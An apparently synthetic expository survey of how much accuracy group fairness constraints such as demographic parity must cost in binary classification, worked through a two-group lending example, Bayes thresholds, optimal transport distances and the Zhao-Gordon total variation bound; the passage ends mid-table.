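# Lower Bounds on the Accuracy Cost of Group Fairness in Classification

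## Classification error, group fairness and optimal transport

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into accepted and rejected. Group fairness criteria require the rule to treat demographic groups alike in some statistical respect, and the simplest criterion is equal acceptance rates. Meeting it can make the classifier less accurate. The question is how many more mistakes a lender must make, whatever algorithm it uses, if it has to accept two groups at equal rates.

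The words "whatever algorithm" make this a question about the population rather than any particular software, because a lower bound on the number of mistakes has to hold for every rule a lender could write down. Since 2019, researchers have proved several such bounds and, in some settings, exact formulas. These results draw on the theory of optimal classification and on optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

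### The best possible classifier

Suppose the lender knows some features of each applicant, such as income and credit history, and perhaps also the applicant's demographic group. Each applicant has a label: positive for someone who would repay the loan, negative for someone who would default. The lender has to decide before it learns the label. It makes an error when it accepts a person who would default or rejects a person who would repay, and the error rate counts both mistakes equally. (Real lenders usually lose more on a default than on a missed customer, so this is a simplification.)

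An applicant's features rarely determine whether they will repay a loan. Of a hundred applicants with identical features, perhaps ninety will repay. The *Bayes score* of an applicant is this true probability of a positive label given the features, and given the group where the classifier uses it. Lenders cannot observe the score directly and estimate it from past data, but much of the theory assumes that they know it exactly. This assumption is harmless for a lower bound, because a lender with worse information cannot make fewer mistakes than the best possible lender who knows the scores.

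If an applicant's score is η, accepting them leads to an error with probability 1 − η and rejecting them leads to one with probability η, so the best decision is to accept when η is at least 1/2. This rule is the Bayes classifier. Its chance of error on that applicant is min(η, 1 − η), and the average of this quantity over the population is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach without a fairness constraint. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the fact that this calculation needs only the scores, not the features behind them. Reversing the Bayes classifier's decision on one applicant replaces the smaller error probability with the larger, which adds |2η − 1| to the expected number of errors. This increase is zero when η is 1/2 and approaches one as η nears 0 or 1.

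A small invented population, the *two-group example*, lets us compare the bounds. Its two groups are equal in size. In group 1, 60% of people have a 0.9 chance of the positive label, and in group 2, only 20% do. Everyone else has a 0.2 chance. For now, the lender sees only each applicant's group and score.

The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members who have the positive label. For group 1 it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and for group 2 it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. The Bayes classifier accepts exactly the people with a score of 0.9. It is wrong about a tenth of the people it accepts and a fifth of those it rejects, so its error rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14 in group 1 and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.18 in group 2. The average, 0.16, is the Bayes error.

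| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with Bayes score 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Share with Bayes score 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Base rate | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Acceptance rate of the Bayes classifier | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Error rate of the Bayes classifier | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The difference of 0.28 between the base rates is fairly large. For comparison, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports two-year reoffending rates of 51% among black and 39% among white criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, a difference of 0.12.

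### Fairness criteria and kinds of classifier

*Demographic parity* requires predictions to be statistically independent of group membership. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that the groups have equal rates of positive predictions. The *parity gap*, the difference between the two groups' rates, measures how far a classifier is from demographic parity. Many theorems allow a gap up to a chosen tolerance. In the two-group example, the Bayes classifier has a parity gap of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

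Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the idea to the four-fifths rule that a California employment commission used in 1971. Under that rule, the ratio of the acceptance rates should be at least 0.8. In the example, the ratio is one third.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender can satisfy demographic parity while accepting qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. They also pointed out that parity can rule out a perfect predictor, which would accept each group at its base rate and so violate parity where base rates differ.

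Their alternative, *equalized odds*, requires every group to have the same true positive rate (the share of people with positive labels whom the classifier accepts) and the same false positive rate (the share of people with negative labels whom it accepts). *Equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates, so people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan in every group. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria, since its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group.

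The Bayes classifier in the two-group example is not perfect, and it satisfies neither. Of every 100 people in group 1, 62 would repay, and the classifier accepts 54 of those 62, a true positive rate of 0.87. In group 2, 34 of every 100 would repay, and it accepts 18 of them, a rate of 0.53. Among people who would not repay, it accepts 6 of 38 in group 1 and 2 of 66 in group 2, for false positive rates of 0.16 and 0.03.

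Two famous theorems from the same years show that fairness criteria conflict with one another, but do not show how much accuracy is lost by imposing a single criterion. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, no risk score can correspond to the same probability in each group and also have equal averages across groups, both among people with positive labels and among people with negative ones. Chouldechova proved that, when base rates differ, a classifier whose acceptances are equally often, but not always, correct in both groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate across groups.

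The two-group example contains Chouldechova's conflict. Exactly 90% of accepted people repay in either group, yet the error rates just given are far apart. Her proof is one identity, in which p is a group's base rate and v is the share of accepted people who have the positive label:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate.

With the same v in both groups and different values of p, the two rates cannot both match.

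Theorems about accuracy also have to specify which classifiers they cover. A *group-aware* classifier takes group membership as an input and can, for example, apply a different threshold to each group, while a *group-blind* classifier uses only the other features. Hardt and colleagues stress that hiding group membership does not by itself equalize anything, because other features often predict it. But using it openly can be a legal problem, because basing decisions on group membership amounts to "disparate treatment", as del Barrio and colleagues note.

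A *randomized classifier* gives each input a probability of a positive decision instead of a fixed decision. Without randomization, the lender in the two-group example can accept both scores, one of them or neither in each group. The possible acceptance rates are then 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 for group 1, and 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 for group 2. Only 0 and 1 are on both lists, so the lender can achieve parity only by accepting nobody or everybody.

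With a lottery, the lender can reach every acceptance rate in between. To accept 40% of group 2, it can accept everyone with a score of 0.9 (20% of the group) and each person with a score of 0.2 (the other 80%) with probability 1/4, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.4. The problem largely goes away when scores vary continuously, because moving a threshold can produce any acceptance rate.

### What a theorem can bound

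The *fair error* is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach while meeting the stated fairness constraint. The *cost of fairness* is the fair error minus the Bayes error. Both are easy to confuse with the error rate of a particular fair algorithm, which is what experiments measure.

Suppose a bank trains a classifier that satisfies parity and makes errors on 35% of applicants. Sampling error aside, this shows only that the fair error is at most 0.35. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) motivate *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* with this ambiguity: when accuracy falls after a fairness intervention, the fall may be unavoidable or an artifact of the algorithm.

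In the two-group example, rejecting everyone satisfies parity but misclassifies the 48% of the population who would have repaid. So the lowest error of any fair classifier is between 0.16 and 0.48, and requiring parity raises the lowest achievable error by between 0 and 0.32. Raising the lower end of that range requires an argument that covers every fair classifier.

Such an argument can prove a lower bound on the fair error without showing that fairness has any cost. If every applicant has a Bayes score of exactly 1/2, every classifier, fair or unfair, is wrong half the time. The best possible lower bound on the fair error is then 0.5, but the cost of fairness is zero. The same problem can be harder to notice when the bound is weak. In the two-group example, a proof that the fair error is at least 0.15 would be correct but compatible with zero cost, because the Bayes error is already 0.16.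 The distinction matters for the first lower bound in the literature, from Zhao and Gordon's *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), because it is a bound on total error.

The difference disappears in *noiseless data*, where features and group determine the label. The Bayes error is then zero, so every error of the best fair classifier is part of the cost of fairness.

The separation is explicit in regression, where the prediction is a number and mean squared error replaces the error rate. In *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022), the smallest possible squared loss under parity is the sum of two terms. The first is the loss of the best unconstrained predictor, which remains because the outcome cannot be predicted perfectly. Only the second, which parity adds, measures the loss in accuracy due to fairness.

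### Distances between distributions

Demographic parity requires the classifier's outputs to have the same distribution in every group. Roughly, the further apart the groups' scores or labels are to begin with, the more decisions the lender has to change. Stating the bounds therefore requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For yes-or-no labels, it is the difference between the base rates, which is 0.28 in the two-group example.

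The other distances are based on moving people, or more abstractly probability mass, from one distribution to the other. As a separate example, suppose half the members of one group have 0 points on some scale and half have 1, while in another group half have 1 point and half have 2. A *coupling* of the two distributions is a joint distribution that has them as its marginals. It can serve as a plan for moving the first onto the second, because it gives the amount of mass that goes from each starting value to each final value. For finite distributions, as Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) explain in *Statistical optimal transport*, a coupling is a table of nonnegative numbers with the first distribution as its row sums and the second as its column sums. Here are three couplings for the example, with the transport cost of each.

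| Plan | Share of mass that moves | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the half at 1 in place; move the half at 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Move everyone up by one point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split each starting half equally between 1 and 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

The smallest share of mass that any plan has to move is again the total variation distance, here 0.5. The smallest average distance is the *Wasserstein distance* W1, and the square root of the smallest average squared distance is W2. Both equal 1 here. These criteria rank plans differently. The share of mass moved is smallest when as many people as possible stay where they are, even if the rest move far. The average squared distance tends to be smaller with many short moves than with a few long ones. The average distance is the same for all three plans, because each moves mass only upward and so the average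 move equals the difference in means.

Total variation doesn't depend on how far mass moves. If the second group had 1 and 1,000 points instead of 1 and 2, the total variation distance would still be 0.5, while W1 would rise from 1 to 500.

If both distributions are supported on the same two values x and y, and the first puts probability λ on x while the second puts probability τ on x, then probability |λ − τ| must move a distance |x − y|. This gives W1 = |λ − τ| · |x − y| and W2 = √|λ − τ| · |x − y|. The Bayes scores in the two-group example have this form, with x = 0.9 and y = 0.2.

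More generally, on the real line there is a best plan that needs no search: match people by rank, the lowest with the lowest and the highest with the highest. Chewi and colleagues prove this for W1, and the same plan is also optimal for W2. To write down its cost, let F⁻¹ and G⁻¹ be the two quantile functions, so that F⁻¹(0.3), for example, is the value at the 30th percentile of the first distribution. Then

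W1 = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du and W2² = ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))² du.

In the case with points, the two quantile functions are 0 and 1 over the lower half of the ranks, and 1 and 2 over the upper half. They differ by 1 at every rank, so both integrals equal 1. The formula suits binary classification because the Bayes score is a single number. With three or more classes the score is a vector, and *Conditional Wasserstein Barycenters and Interpolation/Extrapolation of Distributions* (2021) explains that averaging distributions in two or more dimensions has no explicit solution and requires complex numerical optimization.

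If every group must end up with the same output distribution, a natural choice is a *barycenter*, a distribution that minimizes the weighted sum of distances, or squared distances, to the given distributions. For squared W2 on the real line, the barycenter is unique, and its quantile function is the weighted average of the original quantile functions. *Wasserstein barycenters on metric graphs* (2026) includes a proof of this standard fact.

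With equal weights, the barycenter in the example with points has half its mass at 0.5 and half at 1.5, and its squared W2 distance to each group is 0.25. Pooling the two groups instead puts a quarter of the mass at 0, half at 1 and a quarter at 2. The pooled distribution's squared W2 distance to each group is 0.5, twice as large.

W1 behaves differently. *Wasserstein medians* (Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger, 2023) shows that with two equally weighted distributions, every mixture of the two minimizes the sum of W1 distances, including the pooled distribution. With unequal weights, the only minimizer is the distribution with the larger weight. Fairness research uses both kinds of barycenter. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020), the barycenter for squared W2 gives the output distribution of the best fair predictor. Xian and colleagues use W1 for classification, with the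 restriction that every output must be an actual decision.

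## The accuracy-fairness frontier before the lower bounds, 2009 to 2018

Early work on demographic parity was mostly about building classifiers. In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009) set the task of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute, proposed two methods and tested them on data. Such experiments give only an upper bound on the lowest error a fair classifier can achieve. When base rates differ between groups, parity rules out a perfect predictor, so in noiseless data it must reduce accuracy by some amount. Hardt and colleagues wrote that the loss could be substantial, but did not calculate it.

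Calculating it requires knowing what the best fair classifier looks like. Two papers from 2017 worked this out for demographic parity.

### A threshold for each group

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied the decision to detain a defendant before trial. The label is positive if the defendant would commit a violent crime when released, and each detention has a cost c, measured in violent crimes prevented. If d(x) is the probability of detaining a person with features x, and η(x) is that person's Bayes score, the utility of the rule is

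E[d(X)(η(X) − c)].

Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose score is at least c. When c is 1/2, maximizing this utility is the same as minimizing the error rate, which equals E[η(X)] − 2E[d(X)(η(X) − 1/2)].

Under demographic parity, the best rule for any given common detention rate detains the riskiest people in each group. If a rule detains one person and releases someone in the same group with a higher score, swapping the two leaves the rate unchanged and raises the utility. So the best fair rule has one threshold per group, and only the common rate is left to choose.

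The theorem assumes that scores have a positive density on the whole interval from 0 to 1, which guarantees a threshold for every rate. In *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, Alabdulmohsin (2020) proved that the best fair rule in a broader setting still uses a separate threshold for each group, possibly with randomization at the threshold.

For each common acceptance rate in the two-group example, the lender first accepts people with a score of 0.9, then fills any remaining places by lottery from those with a score of 0.2.

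| Acceptance rate in both groups | Error rate, group 1 | Error rate, group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The average error is linear in the acceptance rate between 0 and 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.6 and 1, so the minimum is 0.28, at an acceptance rate of 0.6. This is the fair error for a group-aware lender, and the cost of fairness is 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12. All the extra errors are in group 2, where the lender accepts half of the people with a 0.2 chance of repaying. Rejecting people with a score of 0.9 in group 1 would be worse, because each rejection would add 0.8 expected errors, while each extra acceptance in group 2 adds 0.6.

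Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated the loss from fairness constraints using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They trained a risk model without race as an input and compared rules that each detain 30% of defendants. They tested demographic parity, equal false positive rates, and a conditional form of parity that requires equal detention rates only among people with a similar number of prior convictions.

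| Constraint | Share of detainees whom the unconstrained rule would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Parity given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The unconstrained rule, which applies a single threshold to everyone, detains 40% of black and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not later commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of black and 14% of white defendants.

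These percentages are increases relative to the violent crime that remains under the unconstrained rule, and they hold the number of detainees constant. They are therefore not costs of fairness in the sense used here, because the fair error is an error rate and allows any common rate of detention. When the number of detainees is constant, the court must jail one more harmless person for each additional violent reoffender it releases, which adds two errors. The figures also use the model's estimated scores in place of the true ones.

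### Fairness as a failure to predict the group

The results so far concern exact parity. Menon and Williamson studied the whole range of tradeoffs between accuracy and fairness in *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), published the next year as *The cost of fairness in binary classification*. They start from the idea that a classifier is unfair to the extent that its decisions reveal people's groups.

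Suppose that someone sees only the lender's decisions in the two-group example, and guesses "group 1" for everyone accepted and "group 2" for everyone rejected. Under the Bayes classifier, the guess is wrong for 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The average of these two rates, 0.3, is the *balanced error*. In general,

acceptance rate in group 1 − acceptance rate in group 2 = 1 − 2 × balanced error.

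Here, this gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, the parity gap already calculated. Under demographic parity, the balanced error is 1/2, the same as random guessing.

The ratio of acceptance rates fits the same scheme if the two kinds of wrong guess are weighted differently. If group 1 has the higher acceptance rate, the four-fifths rule holds exactly when 4/9 of the error rate in group 1 plus 5/9 of the error rate in group 2 is at least 4/9. For the Bayes classifier this sum is only 0.29, so it fails the rule.

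A balanced error above 0.5 also means that the decisions reveal information about group membership. If the lender accepted 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, the balanced error would be 0.7, but reversing the guess would reduce it to 0.3. Menon and Williamson therefore measure the fairness of a classifier f by the smaller of two risks, that of f and that of its reverse, 1 − f.

They write both goals as *cost-sensitive risks*, which give a weight of 1 − c to each false negative and c to each false positive. Let f(x) be the probability of accepting a person with features x. That person's expected contribution to the risk for the label is

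(1 − c)η(x)(1 − f(x)) + c(1 − η(x))f(x) = (1 − c)η(x) + (c − η(x))f(x).

Let η̄(x) be the probability that a person with features x belongs to group 1, and let c̄ be the corresponding weight for wrong guesses about the group. The contribution to the risk for guessing the group is the same expression with bars, (1 − c̄)η̄(x) + (c̄ − η̄(x))f(x).

The lender wants the label risk to be low and the group risk to be high, so it minimizes the label risk minus λ times the group risk, where λ is the importance of fairness. The terms without f do not depend on the decision. What remains is the average of −s(x)f(x), with

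s(x) = η(x) − c − λ(η̄(x) − c̄).

No constraint links one person's decision to another's any more, so the lender can minimize for each x separately. It accepts when s(x) is positive and rejects when s(x) is negative. When s(x) is zero, both decisions are equally good.

This moves the threshold from c to c + λ(η̄(x) − c̄). For positive λ, an applicant who is more likely to be in group 1, given their features, needs a higher score. The formula also covers group-blind classifiers, for which η̄(x) can be anything between 0 and 1. A group-aware lender knows the group, so η̄ is always 1 or 0 and the threshold takes only two values, c + λ(1 − c̄) in group 1 and c − λc̄ in group 2.

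With c = c̄ = 1/2, the thresholds in the two-group example are (1 + λ)/2 for group 1 and (1 − λ)/2 for group 2. When λ is below 0.6, the rule matches the Bayes classifier and the parity gap is 0.4. When λ is between 0.6 and 0.8, the lender accepts everyone in group 2 and 60% of group 1, so the gap is 0.4 in favor of group 2. Parity is possible only at λ = 0.6, where the threshold in group 2 is exactly 0.2 and accepting people with that score at random leaves the combined objective unchanged. Knowing this λ does not identify the fair classifier, because the lender must still choose the probability of acceptance at that score. Menon and Williamson discuss this problem, noting that the best constrained classifier is among the minimizers of the combined risk for some λ, but other minimizers may violate the constraint.

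The formula also suggests a simple algorithm that estimates η and η̄ separately, combines them, and adjusts λ without retraining either model. On a German credit dataset, with age above 25 as the group, the algorithm was competitive with a purpose-built method by Zafar and colleagues and had lower error at higher levels of fairness.

### The frontier

Menon and Williamson's *fairness frontier*, F(τ), is the lowest label risk among classifiers whose fairness is at least τ, minus the lowest label risk among all classifiers. With c = 1/2, the label risk is half the error rate, so 2F(τ) is the smallest increase in error rate needed to reach fairness τ.

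F never falls as τ rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. F is also convex. Suppose we take the best classifiers for two different levels of fairness and toss a fair coin for each applicant to decide which to use. The label risk of this mixture is the average of the two risks. Its fairness is at least the average of the two levels, because the fairness measure is the smaller of two linear functions. The best classifier for the middle level has no more risk than the mixture, so F at the midpoint is at most the average of its values at the ends. Each equal step towards parity therefore raises the minimum label risk by at least as much as the one before. The argument needs a fairness measure of this form, and does not apply to the ratio of acceptance rates.

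When there are finitely many kinds of applicant, finding a point on the frontier is a linear program: the unknowns are acceptance probabilities, and both the risk and the constraints are linear in them. For the two-group example there are four unknowns. Let a₁ and b₁ be the probabilities of accepting someone in group 1 with a score of 0.9 and 0.2, and let a₂ and b₂ be the same for group 2. The lender has to minimize the error rate

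0.48 − 0.24a₁ + 0.12b₁ − 0.08a₂ + 0.24b₂

subject to 0.6a₁ + 0.4b₁ = 0.2a₂ + 0.8b₂, with all four between 0 and 1. The solution is a₁ = a₂ = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1/2, which gives 0.28 again. If the lender may leave a parity gap of δ, the equation becomes a pair of inequalities, and the cost for δ up to 0.4 is 0.3 × (0.4 − δ). This frontier is a straight line because all the reversed decisions concern people with the same score. With more score values, the lender would use up the cheapest reversals first and the line would bend.

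Some fairness is free. If the Bayes classifier already has fairness τ*, then F(τ) = 0 for every τ up to τ*. Menon and Williamson break τ* down further. Apart from the check on the reversed classifier, it is the sum of

- the lowest risk that any classifier could have in guessing the group from the features, and
- the average of |η̄(x) − c̄| over the people for whom η and η̄ are on opposite sides of their thresholds, counting everyone else as zero.

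They call this kind of disagreement *disalignment*. It is high when the people likely to have positive labels are not the people likely to be in group 1. The lowest risk is high when the groups have similar features. In the two-group example, the lowest risk is zero because the lender sees the group. The disagreement comes from the members of group 1 with a score of 0.2, who are 20% of the population, and the members of group 2 with a score of 0.9, who are 10%. So τ* = 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15, which corresponds to the parity gap of 0.4.

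Beyond τ*, the frontier depends on which decisions change. If the best fair classifier needs no lottery, F(τ) is the average of |η(x) − c| over the people whose decision differs from the Bayes classifier's, again counting everyone else as zero. With a lottery, each person counts in proportion to the change in their acceptance probability. In the example, the lottery changes the decision for 20% of the population, all at a distance of 0.3 from the threshold, so F is 0.06 and the cost is twice that, 0.12. The formula is exact, but using it requires λ, and it doesn't specify how λ depends on τ.

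One of their illustrations is simple enough to solve by hand. A single feature x is uniform between −1 and 1. The label is positive exactly when x > 0, and a person belongs to group 1 exactly when x > t, for some t from 0 up to 1. Both c and c̄ are 1/2. The Bayes classifier accepts everyone with x > 0 and makes no errors about the label. As a guess about the group it is wrong only between 0 and t, a share t/2 of the population, so τ* = t/4. To hide the group better, the lender has to reverse decisions outside that interval, and each reversal adds one error about the label for one error about the group. Hence

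F(τ) = max(0, τ − t/4), for τ up to 1/4.

When t is 0, label and group coincide, and any gain in fairness lowers accuracy. As t grows, label and group differ for more applicants, and the range of fairness levels achievable without losing accuracy widens. If the label is positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the Bayes classifier and this range stay the same, but the frontier becomes a curve. The curve starts almost flat because the lender can first change decisions for applicants near x = 0, whose scores are close to 1/2, with little loss of accuracy.

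When t is above 0, the right-hand end of this frontier is not demographic parity, because group 1 is smaller than group 2 and setting c̄ to 1/2 counts wrong guesses per person instead of per group. At t = 1/2, the highest level, τ = 1/4, requires an error rate of 1/4. Parity requires an error rate of only 1/6, which the lender achieves by accepting the third of group 2 that has positive labels and a random third of group 1. The measure is equivalent to the parity gap only if c̄ equals group 1's share of the population.

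### Explicit thresholds

Neither 2017 paper gave the thresholds as a function of the parity gap a lender will tolerate. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues (2019) derived an explicit threshold for exact equal opportunity. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derived explicit thresholds for any tolerated gap using the generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard tool from statistical testing.

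The original lemma identifies the test with the best chance of detecting a real effect, given a limit on false alarms. Its solution is to include the outcomes that offer the most detection per unit of false alarm. Fair classification has the same structure. Accepting a person with score η changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2η − 1. It also changes the parity gap, in proportion to 1/p₁ for a member of group 1 and −1/p₂ for a member of group 2, where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. By the lemma, the lender should accept when the gain in accuracy exceeds some multiple t of the contribution to the gap (a different t from the one in the step example). The thresholds are therefore

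1/2 + t/(2p₁) in group 1 and 1/2 − t/(2p₂) in group 2.

If the Bayes classifier is already within the tolerance, t is zero. Otherwise, the gap shrinks steadily as t moves away from zero, and a one-dimensional search finds the value of t at which the gap equals the tolerance. The smaller group gets the larger shift because changing its acceptance rate by one percentage point affects fewer people.

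In the two-group example, p₁ and p₂ are both 1/2, and any tolerance below 0.4 gives t = 0.3, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2. This multiplier means that reducing the parity gap by one percentage point adds 0.3 percentage points to the error rate.

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, extended the method to any unfairness measure that is linear in the acceptance probabilities, and proved that the trade-off curve is convex for every such measure. They also cover more than two groups, several constraints at once, and classifiers that cannot use group membership. They credit Chen and colleagues (2023) with another description of the optimum for certain measures, as the Bayes classifier with some decisions flipped at random. In the two-group example, the lender reaches the fair error by flipping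 each rejection in group 2 with probability 1/2. Other researchers derived the same optimum under parity using optimal transport.

All these formulas depend on the distribution of scores in each group, which a lender has to estimate. Base rates are much easier to measure, but they do not determine the cost. Corbett-Davies and colleagues constructed two hypothetical populations with equal average risk in which a single threshold still gives unequal detention rates, because one population has more people at high risk. Conversely, groups with different base rates can have equal acceptance rates. Suppose that group 1 stays as it is in the two-group example, but 60% of group 2 now have a score of 0.55 and the rest have 0.025. The base rates are still 0.62 and 0.34, but the Bayes classifier accepts 60% of each group, so the cost of parity is zero instead of 0.12. A formula that uses only base rates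 therefore cannot give a positive lower bound on the cost of fairness for this pair of values. Such a formula could still give a positive lower bound on the error of a fair classifier, but neither of the 2017 papers contains one.

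## The total variation bound of 2019

Zhao and Gordon supplied such a formula in 2019. Let β₁ and β₂ be the base rates of the two groups, and let e₁ and e₂ be a classifier's error rates in them. If the classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ |β₁ − β₂|.

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the groups' label distributions, and a lender can calculate it without knowing anyone's score. With the base rates that Chouldechova reported for Broward County, if a classifier flags black and white defendants equally often, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 0.12.

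### The proof

Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts a share u of a group and wrongly rejects a share v. Its error rate in the group is e = u + v. Its acceptance rate r is the base rate, plus the people it wrongly accepts, minus the people it wrongly rejects, so r = β + u − v. Hence

|r − β| = |u − v| ≤ u + v = e.

In words, a classifier whose acceptance rate differs from the base rate by ten percentage points must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. The rest is the triangle inequality, applied to the route from one base rate to the other through the two acceptance rates:

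|β₁ − β₂| ≤ |β₁ − r₁| + |r₁ − r₂| + |r₂ − β₂| ≤ e₁ + |r₁ − r₂| + e₂.

Under parity r₁ = r₂, the middle term is zero, and the theorem follows.

The argument doesn't depend on the features, the algorithm or the amount of training data. It applies to group-aware and group-blind classifiers, whether or not they are randomized, and extends to more than two classes. Within each group, the joint distribution of labels and predictions is a coupling of their two distributions, and the error rate is the probability that the label and prediction differ. The error rate is therefore at least the total variation distance between the two distributions, and the triangle inequality applies as before.

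The two sides of the theorem's inequality are equal only if the common acceptance rate lies between the base rates and neither group has both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. The lender's only errors must then be wrong rejections in the group with the higher base rate and wrong acceptances in the other.

If two error rates add up to at least |β₁ − β₂|, the larger is at least |β₁ − β₂|/2. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), which Zhao and Gordon wrote with Coston and Adel, gives the result in this form and notes that the loss could be large in criminal justice, where base rates can differ a lot. In the Broward County figures, half the difference is 0.06.

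The bound is zero when the base rates are equal. It is largest when everyone in group 1 has the positive label and nobody in group 2 does. Any classifier with a common acceptance rate r then has error rates of 1 − r in group 1 and r in group 2, which add up to 1, the same total the lender would expect from tossing a coin.

If the lender may leave a parity gap of δ, the middle term stays in the inequality, and

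e₁ + e₂ ≥ |β₁ − β₂| − δ.

This bound reaches zero when δ equals the difference in base rates, which is the parity gap of a perfect predictor. The bound doesn't apply to equalized odds, because a perfect predictor satisfies that criterion. A gap of that size doesn't guarantee a low error, though. A lender could accept 62% of group 1 and 34% of group 2, matching the base rates in the two-group example, and still accept the wrong applicants. Zhao and Gordon left open what further condition would guarantee a small summed error when the gap is no larger than the perfect predictor's.

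### From the sum to the overall error rate

The sum e₁ + e₂ gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. The overall error rate weights them by their population shares p₁ and p₂. Replacing both weights with the smaller one can only lower the total, so

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ ≥ min(p₁, p₂) × (e₁ + e₂) ≥ min(p₁, p₂) × |β₁ − β₂|.

On noiseless data, a group-aware lender can reach this minimum. It accepts exactly the people with positive labels in the larger group, so it makes no errors there. It then has to accept the smaller group at the same rate, which means rejecting some good borrowers at random if that group has the higher base rate, or accepting some defaulters if it has the lower one. Either way, the error rate in the smaller group is exactly |β₁ − β₂|, and the overall error rate equals the bound.

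On such data, this is also the accuracy lost to fairness. If the lender may leave a parity gap of δ, up to the difference in base rates, the same construction gives a loss of min(p₁, p₂) × (|β₁ − β₂| − δ), so the frontier between accuracy and parity gap is a straight line.

This way of minimizing the overall error puts every error in the smaller group. Suppose the base rates are 0.62 and 0.34, the data are noiseless, and one group makes up 5% of the population. The overall error rate under parity is then only 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.014, but the lender makes the wrong decision about 28% of the minority. A lender that monitors only overall accuracy could easily miss this. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, gives the same warning for numerical predictions. When the groups are equal in size, the lender can divide the errors differently without making more of them, because every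 common acceptance rate between the two base rates gives the same total.

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Zhao and Gordon add an algorithm that takes the Bayes classifiers as given and returns a randomized classifier that is fair and as accurate as possible. They use it to show that the bound is tight.

The 2022 version also treats more than two groups. The lender must then give every group the same distribution of predictions, and the groups' errors sum to at least the smallest possible sum of total variation distances from any such distribution to the groups' label distributions. Zhao and Gordon call finding this minimum the TV-Barycenter problem. They write that it has no analytic solution but can be solved efficiently with a linear program.

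With yes-or-no labels, the distance for a group with base rate β is |r − β|, where r is the common acceptance rate. The sum of these distances is smallest when r is the median of the base rates. For three groups with base rates of 0.62, 0.34 and 0.20, the best common acceptance rate is 0.34, and the error rates must add up to at least 0.28 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.42.

### Label noise

In the two-group example, the error rates of any fair classifier add up to at least 0.28. But the Bayes classifier's error rates, 0.14 and 0.18, add up to 0.32. The theorem therefore doesn't show that parity increases error here, although the true increase is 0.12.

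(The fair error in this example is also 0.28, but this is a coincidence, because the fair error is an average over the two groups and the bound applies to their sum. The best fair classifier's error rates add up to 0.56, twice the bound.)

Label noise is the reason. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections both count as errors, but they cancel in the acceptance rate. The exact relation is

e = |r − β| + 2 × min(u, v),

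and the proof drops the last term. On noiseless data the lender can make this term zero by avoiding one kind of error altogether. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2 it can't, because some of the people it accepts will default and some of those it rejects would have repaid.

| Classifier | Group | Wrongly accepted (u) | Wrongly rejected (v) | Error rate | Distance from acceptance rate to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
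| Bayes | 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
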